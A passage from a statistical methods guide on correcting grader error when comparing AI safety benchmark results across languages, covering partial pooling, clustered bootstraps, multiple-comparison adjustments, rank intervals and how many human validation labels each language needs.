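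A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, had an even smaller difference in J, −0.03, but shared validation still gave a gap of −5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero. This grader was 4.1 points worse at accepting correct answers from Gemma 3 than from Qwen, and 1.1 points better at rejecting incorrect ones. These differences partly cancel in J, but both lower Gemma 3's corrected accuracy, by about 5 points in total according to the bias formula.

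It is therefore better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately. This would have revealed the problem with Mistral Large in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in acceptance of correct answers ran from −9.9 to −2.1 points. The running example would also pass the check on J, because the difference between B and A is −0.08 with an interval from about −0.21 to +0.05, which includes zero. The interval is wide because 50 unsafe responses per language are too few to estimate sensitivity well. The difference in specificity is −8 points, and its interval, from about −12.6 to −3.4, excludes zero.

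Fiedler's results in other subjects show that an uncorrected gap can be accurate by chance. In law, Mistral Large's raw grades put the two models' accuracies at 72.3% and 69.8%, when the true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. The grader overestimated both by about 39 points, so the raw gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6. Without reference labels, an evaluator could not have distinguished this result from the one in biology.

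### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model uses partial pooling, which is a compromise between separate and shared validation. It gives each language its own error rates but pulls them towards the average across all the languages, most strongly for languages with few labels.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, built such a model to reanalyse a survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, where 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. The survey's researchers had 13 studies of the test's specificity and 3 of its sensitivity, and merged them as if the test worked equally well in all of them. Gelman and Carpenter noted that the data did not fit constant error rates. Their model lets the specificity in each study j vary around a common mean:

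logit(Sp_j) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Here logit(Sp) is the log-odds of Sp, log(Sp / (1 − Sp)), and σ measures how much specificity varies between studies. Sensitivity has an equation of the same form. If σ is zero, all studies have the same specificity, which corresponds to shared validation. If σ is very large, each study's specificity is estimated almost entirely from its own data. The model estimates σ from the data. In a benchmark, j would stand for a language instead of a study.

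A few studies are not enough to estimate σ well. With a weak prior on σ, the 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 16%, although only 1.5% of people had tested positive. Three sensitivity studies were too few to rule out that the test had missed most infections in this survey. A tighter prior, which assumed that error rates vary only moderately between studies, gave an interval from 0.1% to 2.1%. An evaluator with validation samples in three languages would have the same problem, and should publish the prior on σ and show how the result changes under other priors.

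Partial pooling can also bring back part of a false gap. Suppose the other languages average 98% specificity and σ is 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Language B has a measured specificity of 90% and a true unsafe rate of 5%. Its sensitivity stays at 90%, measured on 50 unsafe responses. The next table shows roughly what happens to language B as the number of safe validation responses falls.

| Safe responses labelled in B | Specificity after pooling | Corrected rate after pooling | Standard error without pooling |
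|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 92.5% | 7.8% | 2.9 points |
| 40 | 95.6% | 11.3% | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 97.3% | 12.9% | 11.4 points |

With 10 labels, the result is almost as wrong as under shared validation, where the corrected rate was 13.6%. A full model would also estimate σ, and a clear outlier such as B would increase that estimate and weaken the pull. But 10 labels are too few to show that B is an outlier.

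Pooling grader error rates across languages assumes that, before seeing the labels, nobody has reason to expect worse grading in one language than in another. Safety benchmarks often violate this assumption, because the languages with the fewest annotators tend to be those with the least training text, where graders may well be worst. Error estimates for these languages would rely most heavily on data from other languages, where the grader behaves differently. If the grader raises more false alarms in low-resource languages, pooling underestimates its false-alarm rate there and leaves the corrected unsafe-response rates too high. These inflated rates then seem to confirm that models are less safe in low-resource languages.

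One remedy is to add a predictor of grader quality to the model, such as the amount of text available in each language. The model would then pull B's estimate towards those of languages with similar values. Gelman and Carpenter recommend a similar step when adjusting for neighbourhoods, because without an informative predictor the model mostly pulls estimates for small neighbourhoods towards the overall average.

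*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies partial pooling to language-model graders across grading rubrics, with about five human-scored examples per rubric. If the pooled model shows that the slope between human and grader scores is probably below about 0.3 for a rubric, the paper recommends investigating the grader's instructions instead of correcting its output. An evaluator could apply the same rule to languages.

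Another approach borrows information from other comparisons but still corrects each result with its own labels. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, tested it on 72 comparisons between prompt variants, with 40 human-labelled items in each. For each comparison, their method learns from the others how to rescale the grader's scores, then estimates the remaining error from that comparison's own labels. If the rescaling fits poorly, the estimate is less precise but not biased in large samples.

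They also prove that a linear rescaling does not improve on PPI++ in large samples. A safe-or-unsafe verdict has only two values, and any rescaling of two values is linear, so rescaling can help only if the grader gives numerical scores.

In *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, Li and Ignatiadis (2025) pull the estimates towards values based on the machine predictions, and choose the strength of the pull to reduce the average error across all the estimates. Emmenegger and colleagues point out that such shrinkage can make the interval for any single estimate unreliable. This is a serious drawback for a reader interested in one language.

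### A bootstrap that keeps translations together

A prompt that elicits an unsafe answer in one language is more likely to do so in translation, so the rates in different languages are correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the translations of a question as a cluster. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, accounting for these clusters made the standard error of a model's average score 1.88 times as large.

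For a difference between languages, the same correlation reduces the uncertainty:

Var(p_B − p_A) = Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2·Cov(p_A, p_B)

Suppose the running example uses translations of the same 1,000 prompts in each language, and the grader's flags have a correlation of 0.3 between languages. The interval for the uncorrected gap then narrows from ±2.6 to ±2.2 points, but the interval for the corrected gap narrows only from ±6.3 to ±6.1, because most of its uncertainty comes from the validation samples. If the validation responses also answer matching prompts and the grader's errors on them are equally correlated, the corrected interval narrows to about ±5.5. Annotators should therefore label responses to the same prompts in each language where possible.

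The bootstrap handles all of this without a separate formula for each case. Fiedler uses one that resamples questions and keeps both models' answers to each question together. Adapted to languages, it has four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts with replacement from the benchmark's 1,000. For each one, take the responses in every language, along with any repeat responses to the same prompt.
2. Redraw the validation samples the way the evaluator collected them. In the running example, this means 50 unsafe and 200 safe responses in each language. If the validation prompts match across languages, keep their responses together as well. If several languages share a validation sample, use the same redraw for all of them.
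3. Recalculate the error rates, the corrected rates and the gap, leaving negative rates as they are.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

This bootstrap works poorly when the validation sample contains few grader errors. If the grader raised no false alarms on the safe responses, every redraw will also show a specificity of 100%. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* found a related weakness for single rates. In its simulations, the nominal 95% bootstrap interval had only about 90% coverage for some specificities, even at a prevalence of 5%.

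A simple repair is to draw each sensitivity and specificity from the Beta distributions in the Bayesian version of the correction, instead of resampling the labels. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (2021) describes a more laborious alternative, which simulates data for each candidate value and keeps the values under which the observed result would not be unusual. The resulting intervals had coverage close to 95% in simulations based on the Santa Clara survey.

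### Many languages and rankings

A benchmark with ten languages allows 45 pairwise comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair looked different in 19% of the simulations. In a comparison of six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before adjustment for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three fell just short of the significance threshold under another defensible analysis.

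The simplest adjustment, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method detects at least as many differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. An evaluator who cares only about differences from English can choose those nine comparisons in advance and adjust for nine instead of 45.

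These methods account for chance but do not correct grader error. The uncorrected gap in the running example is 5.7 standard errors from zero and would remain statistically significant after either adjustment.

Comparisons with English also share any error in the corrected English rate. If the measured specificity in English is one point too low, that rate falls by about 1.1 points for a grader like the one in language A, and every other language looks that much less safe by comparison. Sampling error in the English validation set could therefore be enough to make all nine languages look slightly worse than English. A good English validation sample makes every comparison more accurate.

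Rankings need even more caution. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes free software that calculates a range of plausible ranks for each language. The software first computes simultaneous 95% confidence intervals for the differences between all pairs of languages. A language's best plausible rank is one plus the number of languages that are clearly safer, and its worst is the total number of languages minus the number that are clearly less safe. It takes as input the covariances between the estimates, which the bootstrap above can supply.

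Suppose ten languages have corrected unsafe rates of 2%, 3% and so on up to 11%, each with an independent standard error of 1.5 points, about the same as in language A. Two languages' rates must differ by about 6.7 points to be clearly distinct. The language at 2% could therefore rank anywhere from first (lowest) to seventh, and the one at 11% anywhere from fourth to tenth. The four languages in the middle, at 5% to 8%, could hold any rank.

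Adding languages with small samples makes the ranking even more uncertain. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues could rank the 50 most populous commuting zones in the United States by social mobility fairly precisely, but the ranking became much less informative when they included all the zones. Evaluators who can't label many responses in some languages could rank only the well-measured languages and list the others separately.

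### What to publish with a comparison

Many multilingual studies leave out the figures readers need to check a gap between languages. In their review of 33 papers, Doğruöz and colleagues describe one study that reports the grader's correlation with expert grades only for two languages combined.

Fiedler proposes a checklist for comparisons between models, and most of it also applies to comparisons between languages. Readers need the raw and corrected rates, the estimator used, the grader's error rates with intervals, the number of human labels, and whether any languages shared validation data. For the running example, these fit in a small table.

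| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses graded | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Raw unsafe rate | 6.4% (4.9% to 7.9%) | 14.0% (11.8% to 16.2%) |
| Human labels | 50 unsafe, 200 safe | 50 unsafe, 200 safe |
| Source of validation sample | Language A only | Language B only |
| Sensitivity | 90% (79% to 96%) | 90% (79% to 96%) |
| Specificity | 98% (95% to 99%) | 90% (85% to 93%) |
| Estimator | Rogan-Gladen | Rogan-Gladen |
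| Corrected unsafe rate | 5.0% (1.7% to 7.7%) | 5.0% (0% to 10.4%) |

The evaluator should also publish the gap before and after correction, here 7.6 points (5.0 to 10.2) and 0 points (−6.3 to +6.3), and say whether the intervals include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. If languages shared validation data, the evaluator should give the evidence that the grader's sensitivity and specificity match across them. Without that evidence, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a more favourable result.

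## How many human labels each language needs

Before paying any annotators, an evaluator can decide how precise the comparison has to be and use the variance formulas for the corrected rates to calculate how many labels that requires.

### From a gap to a number of labels

The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose the smallest gap that would matter, δ. A test at the 5% level detects a true gap of that size 80% of the time if the standard error of the measured gap is δ/2.8. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% power.) If both languages are equally precise, each rate needs a standard error of about δ/4.
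2. Guess the true rate, sensitivity and specificity from a pilot. Lee and colleagues start with ten responses of each kind, which is too few here. A grader with 90% specificity has a 35% chance of passing all ten safe responses, so the pilot may not distinguish it from one with 98%. About 50 safe responses would be better, along with a pessimistic guess.
3. Solve for the number of labels, m.
4. Check that the benchmark has enough graded responses. If it has too few, no number of labels will reach the target.

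Let V be the target variance, the square of the required standard error, and n the number of graded responses. For the Rogan-Gladen estimator with a random validation sample,

m = [(1 − θ)·Sp(1 − Sp) + θ·Se(1 − Se)] / [J²·V − p(1 − p)/n]

For predictive values, with the labels split in the best way between flagged and unflagged responses,

m = g·θ(1 − θ) / [V − ρ²·θ(1 − θ)/n], where g = [√(Se(1 − Sp)) + √((1 − Se)·Sp)]²

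As before, ρ is the correlation between the grader's labels and the human labels. Without a grader, the number of human labels needed is θ(1 − θ)/V. When n is very large, the second formula reduces to g times that number, so g is the fraction of those labels still needed with a grader. It ranges from 0 for a perfect grader to 1 for a useless one. Whatever the true rate, g is 0.20 for the grader in language A and 0.36 for the grader in language B.

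The next table gives the number of human labels needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus 2 percentage points, assuming 10,000 graded responses. With intervals of that width, a comparison of two languages can detect a gap of about 4 points. The good grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, as in language A, and the mediocre grader has 90% for both, as in language B.

| True rate | Human labels alone | Good grader, Rogan-Gladen | Good grader, predictive values | Mediocre grader, Rogan-Gladen | Mediocre grader, predictive values |
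|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 270 | 40 | 1,600 | 70 |
| 5% | 460 | 310 | 90 | 1,650 | 170 |
| 10% | 860 | 380 | 180 | 1,730 | 320 |
| 20% | 1,540 | 520 | 350 | 1,900 | 600 |

At every rate in the table, Rogan-Gladen with the mediocre grader needs more labels than using no grader. At a 2% true rate, it needs more than eight times as many.

The smallest predictive-value figures are too low because they rely on the normal approximation. At a 2% rate with the good grader, the formula assigns only about 27 labels to unflagged responses. An evaluator should label roughly 150 unflagged responses whatever the formula gives, for a reason explained below. That raises the good grader's totals to about 155 labels at 2% and 160 at 5%, and the mediocre grader's to about 170 and 210.

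### Checking the number of graded responses

The running example has 1,000 graded responses per language instead of 10,000, so in language A, at a 5% rate, Rogan-Gladen would need about 1,100 labels instead of 310. In language B, the denominator of the first formula is negative, which means that no number of labels is enough. Even if the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, the interval would be plus or minus 2.7 points, and narrowing it to plus or minus 2 would take at least 1,800 graded responses. Correcting with predictive values requires much less data, and 1,000 graded responses are enough for both languages.

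The cheapest balance between grading and labelling depends on their prices. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive it for Rogan-Gladen:

labels / graded responses = √[(A/D) · (cost of grading one response / cost of one label)]

Here A is the variance that one validation label contributes, and D is the variance that one graded response contributes. In language B, A is 0.141 and D is 0.188. If a label costs 200 times as much as generating and grading a response, the evaluator should grade about 16 responses for every label. An interval of plus or minus 2 points would then require about 1,460 labels and 23,900 graded responses.

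A better grader reduces the number of human labels needed more than a bigger benchmark does. *Estimating the cumulative incidence of SARS-CoV-2 with imperfect serological tests* simulated surveys of 10,000 people at a true prevalence of 8%. It measured test quality as the probability that an infected person scores higher than an uninfected one. Reaching 90% power required 2,500 validation samples when that probability was 90%, but only 750 when it was 97.5%.

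### Few unsafe responses in a random sample

At a true unsafe rate of 5%, a random sample of 200 responses contains about 10 unsafe ones. If the grader catches nine of those 10, a 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 60% to 98%. Finding 50 unsafe responses by random sampling would take about 1,000 labels. Labelling only flagged responses would be quicker but would bring back verification bias.

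A poor estimate of sensitivity often adds little error to the corrected rate. In language B, with 10 unsafe and 190 safe responses, uncertainty about sensitivity adds only 0.6 points to the standard error of the corrected rate, compared with 2.6 for specificity.

The exception is a grader that misses most unsafe responses. In the earlier example of a hidden gap, language B had a true rate of 12%, a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 98.5%. A random sample of 200 would contain 24 unsafe responses, and uncertainty about sensitivity would add 3.0 points to the standard error, compared with 2.0 for specificity. An evaluator who suspects a hidden gap therefore needs to label more unsafe responses than is usually advised.

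### The rule of three

The rule of three gives a quick limit on the false-alarm rate when a validation sample contains no false alarms. If the rate were 3%, the chance of seeing none among 100 safe responses would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So 100 clean results still allow a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. In general, zero errors in m cases give a 95% upper limit of about 3/m. (This limit is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/m.)

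In language A, if the grader's sensitivity is 90% and it raises no false alarms on 100 responses that humans labeled safe, the corrected unsafe-response rate could still be anywhere from 3.9% to 7.1%. Lowering the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 1% takes 300 safe responses with no false alarms.

The same rule explains the minimum of 150 labels for unflagged responses. If annotators find no unsafe responses among 150 unflagged ones, up to 2% of the unflagged group could still be unsafe, which would add nearly 2 percentage points to the estimated rate. With only 50 labels, unsafe responses that annotators missed by chance could add nearly 6 points.

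Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that prediction-powered inference has the same problem. If the grader agrees with every human label in the sample, the calculation proceeds as if the grader were perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented responses to each labelled sample, one false alarm and one miss. Their effects on the estimated bias cancel out, but they keep the interval from being too narrow.

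### The best split between safe and unsafe responses

An evaluator who can choose the mix of validation responses should make this part of the Rogan-Gladen variance as small as possible:

(1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m1

where m0 and m1 are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses. At the best split, one more safe response would reduce the variance by exactly as much as one more unsafe response. The reduction from one more response is each term divided by its own sample size, so

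(1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0² = θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m1²

Taking square roots gives the rule:

m0/m1 = (1 − θ)·√(Sp(1 − Sp)) / [θ·√(Se(1 − Se))]

In language B, where sensitivity and specificity are equal, the best ratio of safe to unsafe responses to label is 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. A random sample already has that mix when the unsafe rate is 5%, so the evaluator gains nothing by searching for extra unsafe responses. In language A the best ratio is about 9 to 1, but using it would save only about 5% of the labels. Choi and colleagues, who give the same rule for accuracy scores, point out that finding enough responses of the rarer kind may require extra screening, which their formula leaves out.

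Lee and colleagues propose a simpler rule. With "unsafe" as the positive class, it is

m0/m1 ≈ [(1 − p)/p] · √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

For language B this gives about 6 to 1. The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are close to 100%, which would make the apparent rate close to the true one. In language B the apparent rate is 14% and the true rate is 5%, so the rule overstates how common unsafe responses are. Using the corrected rate from a pilot instead of p would remove most of the error.

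The mistake has little effect, however. With 250 validation labels in language B, a 6 to 1 split gives a validation variance about 7% larger than the best split does. The running example's split of 200 safe and 50 unsafe responses makes it 14% larger, and an equal split makes it 81% larger.

Epidemiologists reached a similar conclusion about rare diseases. *Optimizing prevalence estimates for a novel pathogen* (Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues, 2022) considers how to divide 1,000 antibody tests when about 15% of people have been infected and the test has 93% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The best plan used about a third of the tests for validation, with at least twice as many on known negatives as on known positives. For the same numbers, the rule above gives about three negatives for each positive. Safety evaluators have even more reason to favour labelling safe responses, because unsafe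 rates are often lower than 15%.

### A published figure of 200 labels

Lee and colleagues write that about 200 validation labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. This figure is for unlimited graded responses, equal numbers of correct and incorrect validation responses, and a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The grader also accepts 30% of all answers, the same rate as for incorrect ones, so the corrected accuracy is zero. The interval is narrower than usual because the method cuts it off at zero.

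Even under these conditions, 200 labels seem too few. With 100 labels of each kind, the published code gives an interval about 13 points wide. Narrowing it to less than 10 points takes about 180 of each kind.

The example is also a poor guide to safe models, because zero accuracy corresponds to an unsafe rate of 100%. At an unsafe rate of 5%, the same grader would have 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. An interval 10 points wide would then require about 410 randomly chosen labels, whereas estimating the rate from human labels alone would require about 75.

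### When a grader saves labels

The earlier condition for Rogan-Gladen to beat the same number of human labels assumed equal sensitivity and specificity. With an unlimited supply of graded responses, the general version is

(1 − θ)·Sp(1 − Sp) + θ·Se(1 − Se) < J²·θ(1 − θ)

The next table shows how accurate the grader must be. The second column assumes equal sensitivity and specificity.

| True rate | Sensitivity and specificity both above | Specificity above, if sensitivity is 90% | Specificity above, if sensitivity is 60% |
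|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.1% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 95.8% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 89.0% | 88.6% | 99.0% |

Few graders are known to be this good at low unsafe rates. The check of 400 *IndicSafe* responses gave rough estimates of 64% sensitivity and 95% specificity for GPT-4o, which fail the test at every rate in the table.

Graders often fail this test on other tasks too, even in the easiest case, when about half of the answers are in each class. Lee and colleagues placed seven recent models on the same kind of chart, using human votes from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough to pass, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini passed on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

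Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of grader and graded model. On the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, correction needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only six pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it never did. High grader accuracy did not reliably mean fewer labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when grading GPT-5.5, but correction required four times as many labels as direct checking. With the cost of running the grader included, the six pairs on MMLU-Pro saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair.

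These results are a reason to avoid Rogan-Gladen more than a reason to avoid graders. In large samples, using predictive values never takes more labels than human labelling alone, because g cannot exceed 1. For the GPT-4o estimates above, g is 0.58, so a grader that fails the test in the table would still save about 40% of the labels. However, the evaluator has to draw the sample from the benchmark's own responses, and a small unflagged group would still need extra labels.

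For a random sample analysed with PPI++, Arawjo recommends planning with the effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a grader:

effective labels = m / [1 − ρ²·(1 − m/N)]

where N counts all responses, labelled or not. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the grader if it is below 0.2. But ρ² depends on the unsafe rate as well as on the grader. For the grader in language B it is 0.12 at a true rate of 2%, 0.25 at 5% and 0.53 at 20%. The rule would discard this grader for a very safe model and recommend it for an unsafe one. At the 2% rate, sampling by verdict would still reduce the labelling needed, as long as the unflagged group is large enough.

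### Testing a language against a ceiling

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether each language's unsafe rate is below a fixed ceiling. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the ceiling into a limit on the share of responses that the grader flags, then lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty about the grader.

Suppose the ceiling in language B is 10%. A model exactly at the ceiling would have an apparent rate of 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 18%. With 1,000 graded responses and a validation set of 200 safe and 50 unsafe responses, the standard error at the ceiling is 2.3 points. To keep the risk of passing such a model at 5%, the evaluator sets the limit at 18% minus 1.645 standard errors, or 14.2%. The observed rate is 14.0%, so the model just passes. If the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, the limit would be 16.0%. Having to estimate them therefore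 reduces the test's power. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap" and found it in every practical method they compared.

When a model passes by so little, the result depends heavily on chance. A model with a true rate of 5% would pass only about 54% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 710 safe validation responses in addition to the 50 unsafe ones. Without the grader, human labels on about 180 randomly chosen responses would give the same 80% chance of passing.

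Feng and colleagues acknowledge that tests based on prediction-powered inference have more power than theirs, but they prefer to model the grader's errors explicitly because this helps an evaluator choose a grader. In their main simulation, which used 100 human labels, 10,000 graded responses and a ceiling of 25%, their method beat direct human testing only when the grader was accurate enough.

### What 50 to 100 labels can show

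Several of the validation samples above had 100 or fewer responses per language. The next table gives the half-width of the 95% interval for samples of this size, assuming a true rate of 5% and 1,000 graded responses.

| Method | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, good grader | 5.1 points | 3.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, mediocre grader | 10.7 points | 7.8 points |
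| Predictive values, good grader | 2.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Predictive values, mediocre grader | 3.7 points | 2.7 points |

The predictive-value figures are again optimistic. With 100 labels in language B, 50 would go to unflagged responses. Even if none of those 50 were unsafe, there could still be a 5-point error, by the rule of three.

Detecting a difference between an unsafe-response rate of 5% in one language and 10% in another, with human labels alone and 80% power, takes about 430 labels per language. With 100 labels per language, the second rate would have to be about 17% to be detected with the same power, and with 50 labels, about 24%. Many published gaps between languages are smaller than these.

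Arawjo's advice to collect at least 30 labels per condition is too low for rare unsafe responses. If 5% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing none, and if 2% are unsafe, the chance is 55%. Arawjo derived the advice for small evaluations in general, where scores are usually less lopsided.

Samples of 50 to 100 can still reveal a bad grader. If specificity is 98% in one language and 90% in another, random samples of 100 responses per language would show a statistically significant difference about two times in three. Samples of 50 per language would show one less than 40% of the time, so failing to find a difference would be weak evidence that specificity is the same in both languages.

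### A budget for ten languages

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare nine languages with English. The model's unsafe rate is 5% in English, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 10% in any one of the others. The grader is as accurate in English as the one for language A, but only as accurate as the one for language B in the other nine languages. The benchmark has 1,000 graded responses per language.

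A Bonferroni adjustment for nine comparisons raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.6, so the standard error of each gap must be at most 5/3.6, or about 1.4 points. English should have more labels than any other language because its rate is used in all nine comparisons. If all languages were equally hard to measure, English should have three times as many labels as each of the others (the square root of nine). Here the ratio is smaller because the grader is better in English and only 64 of the 1,000 English responses are flagged.

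The next table shows the cheapest plan for each method. Rogan-Gladen can't reach the target with 1,000 graded responses, so its row assumes 10,000.

| Method | Graded responses per language | Labels in English | Labels in each other language | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values, sampled by verdict | 1,000 | 430 | 320 | 3,310 |
| Human labels alone | None | 1,270 | 580 | 6,490 |
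| Rogan-Gladen, random sample | 10,000 | 1,400 | 1,010 | 10,490 |

In the predictive-value plan, annotators label all 64 flagged English responses and about 365 unflagged ones. In each other language, they label 160 flagged and 160 unflagged responses. Every unflagged group exceeds the minimum of 150. If two people label each response and each spends three minutes on it, labeling takes about 330 hours, not counting the pilot or settling disagreements.

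An evaluator who has only 1,000 labels must either accept a larger minimum detectable gap or compare fewer languages. With the labels spread evenly over ten languages, the smallest detectable gap would be about 9 points at best, such as 5% against 14%. Using them for English and three other languages would keep the original target of 5 points, with about 225 labels in English and 245 in each of the others. The evaluator could still publish raw rates for the remaining six languages, marked as uncorrected and left out of the comparison.
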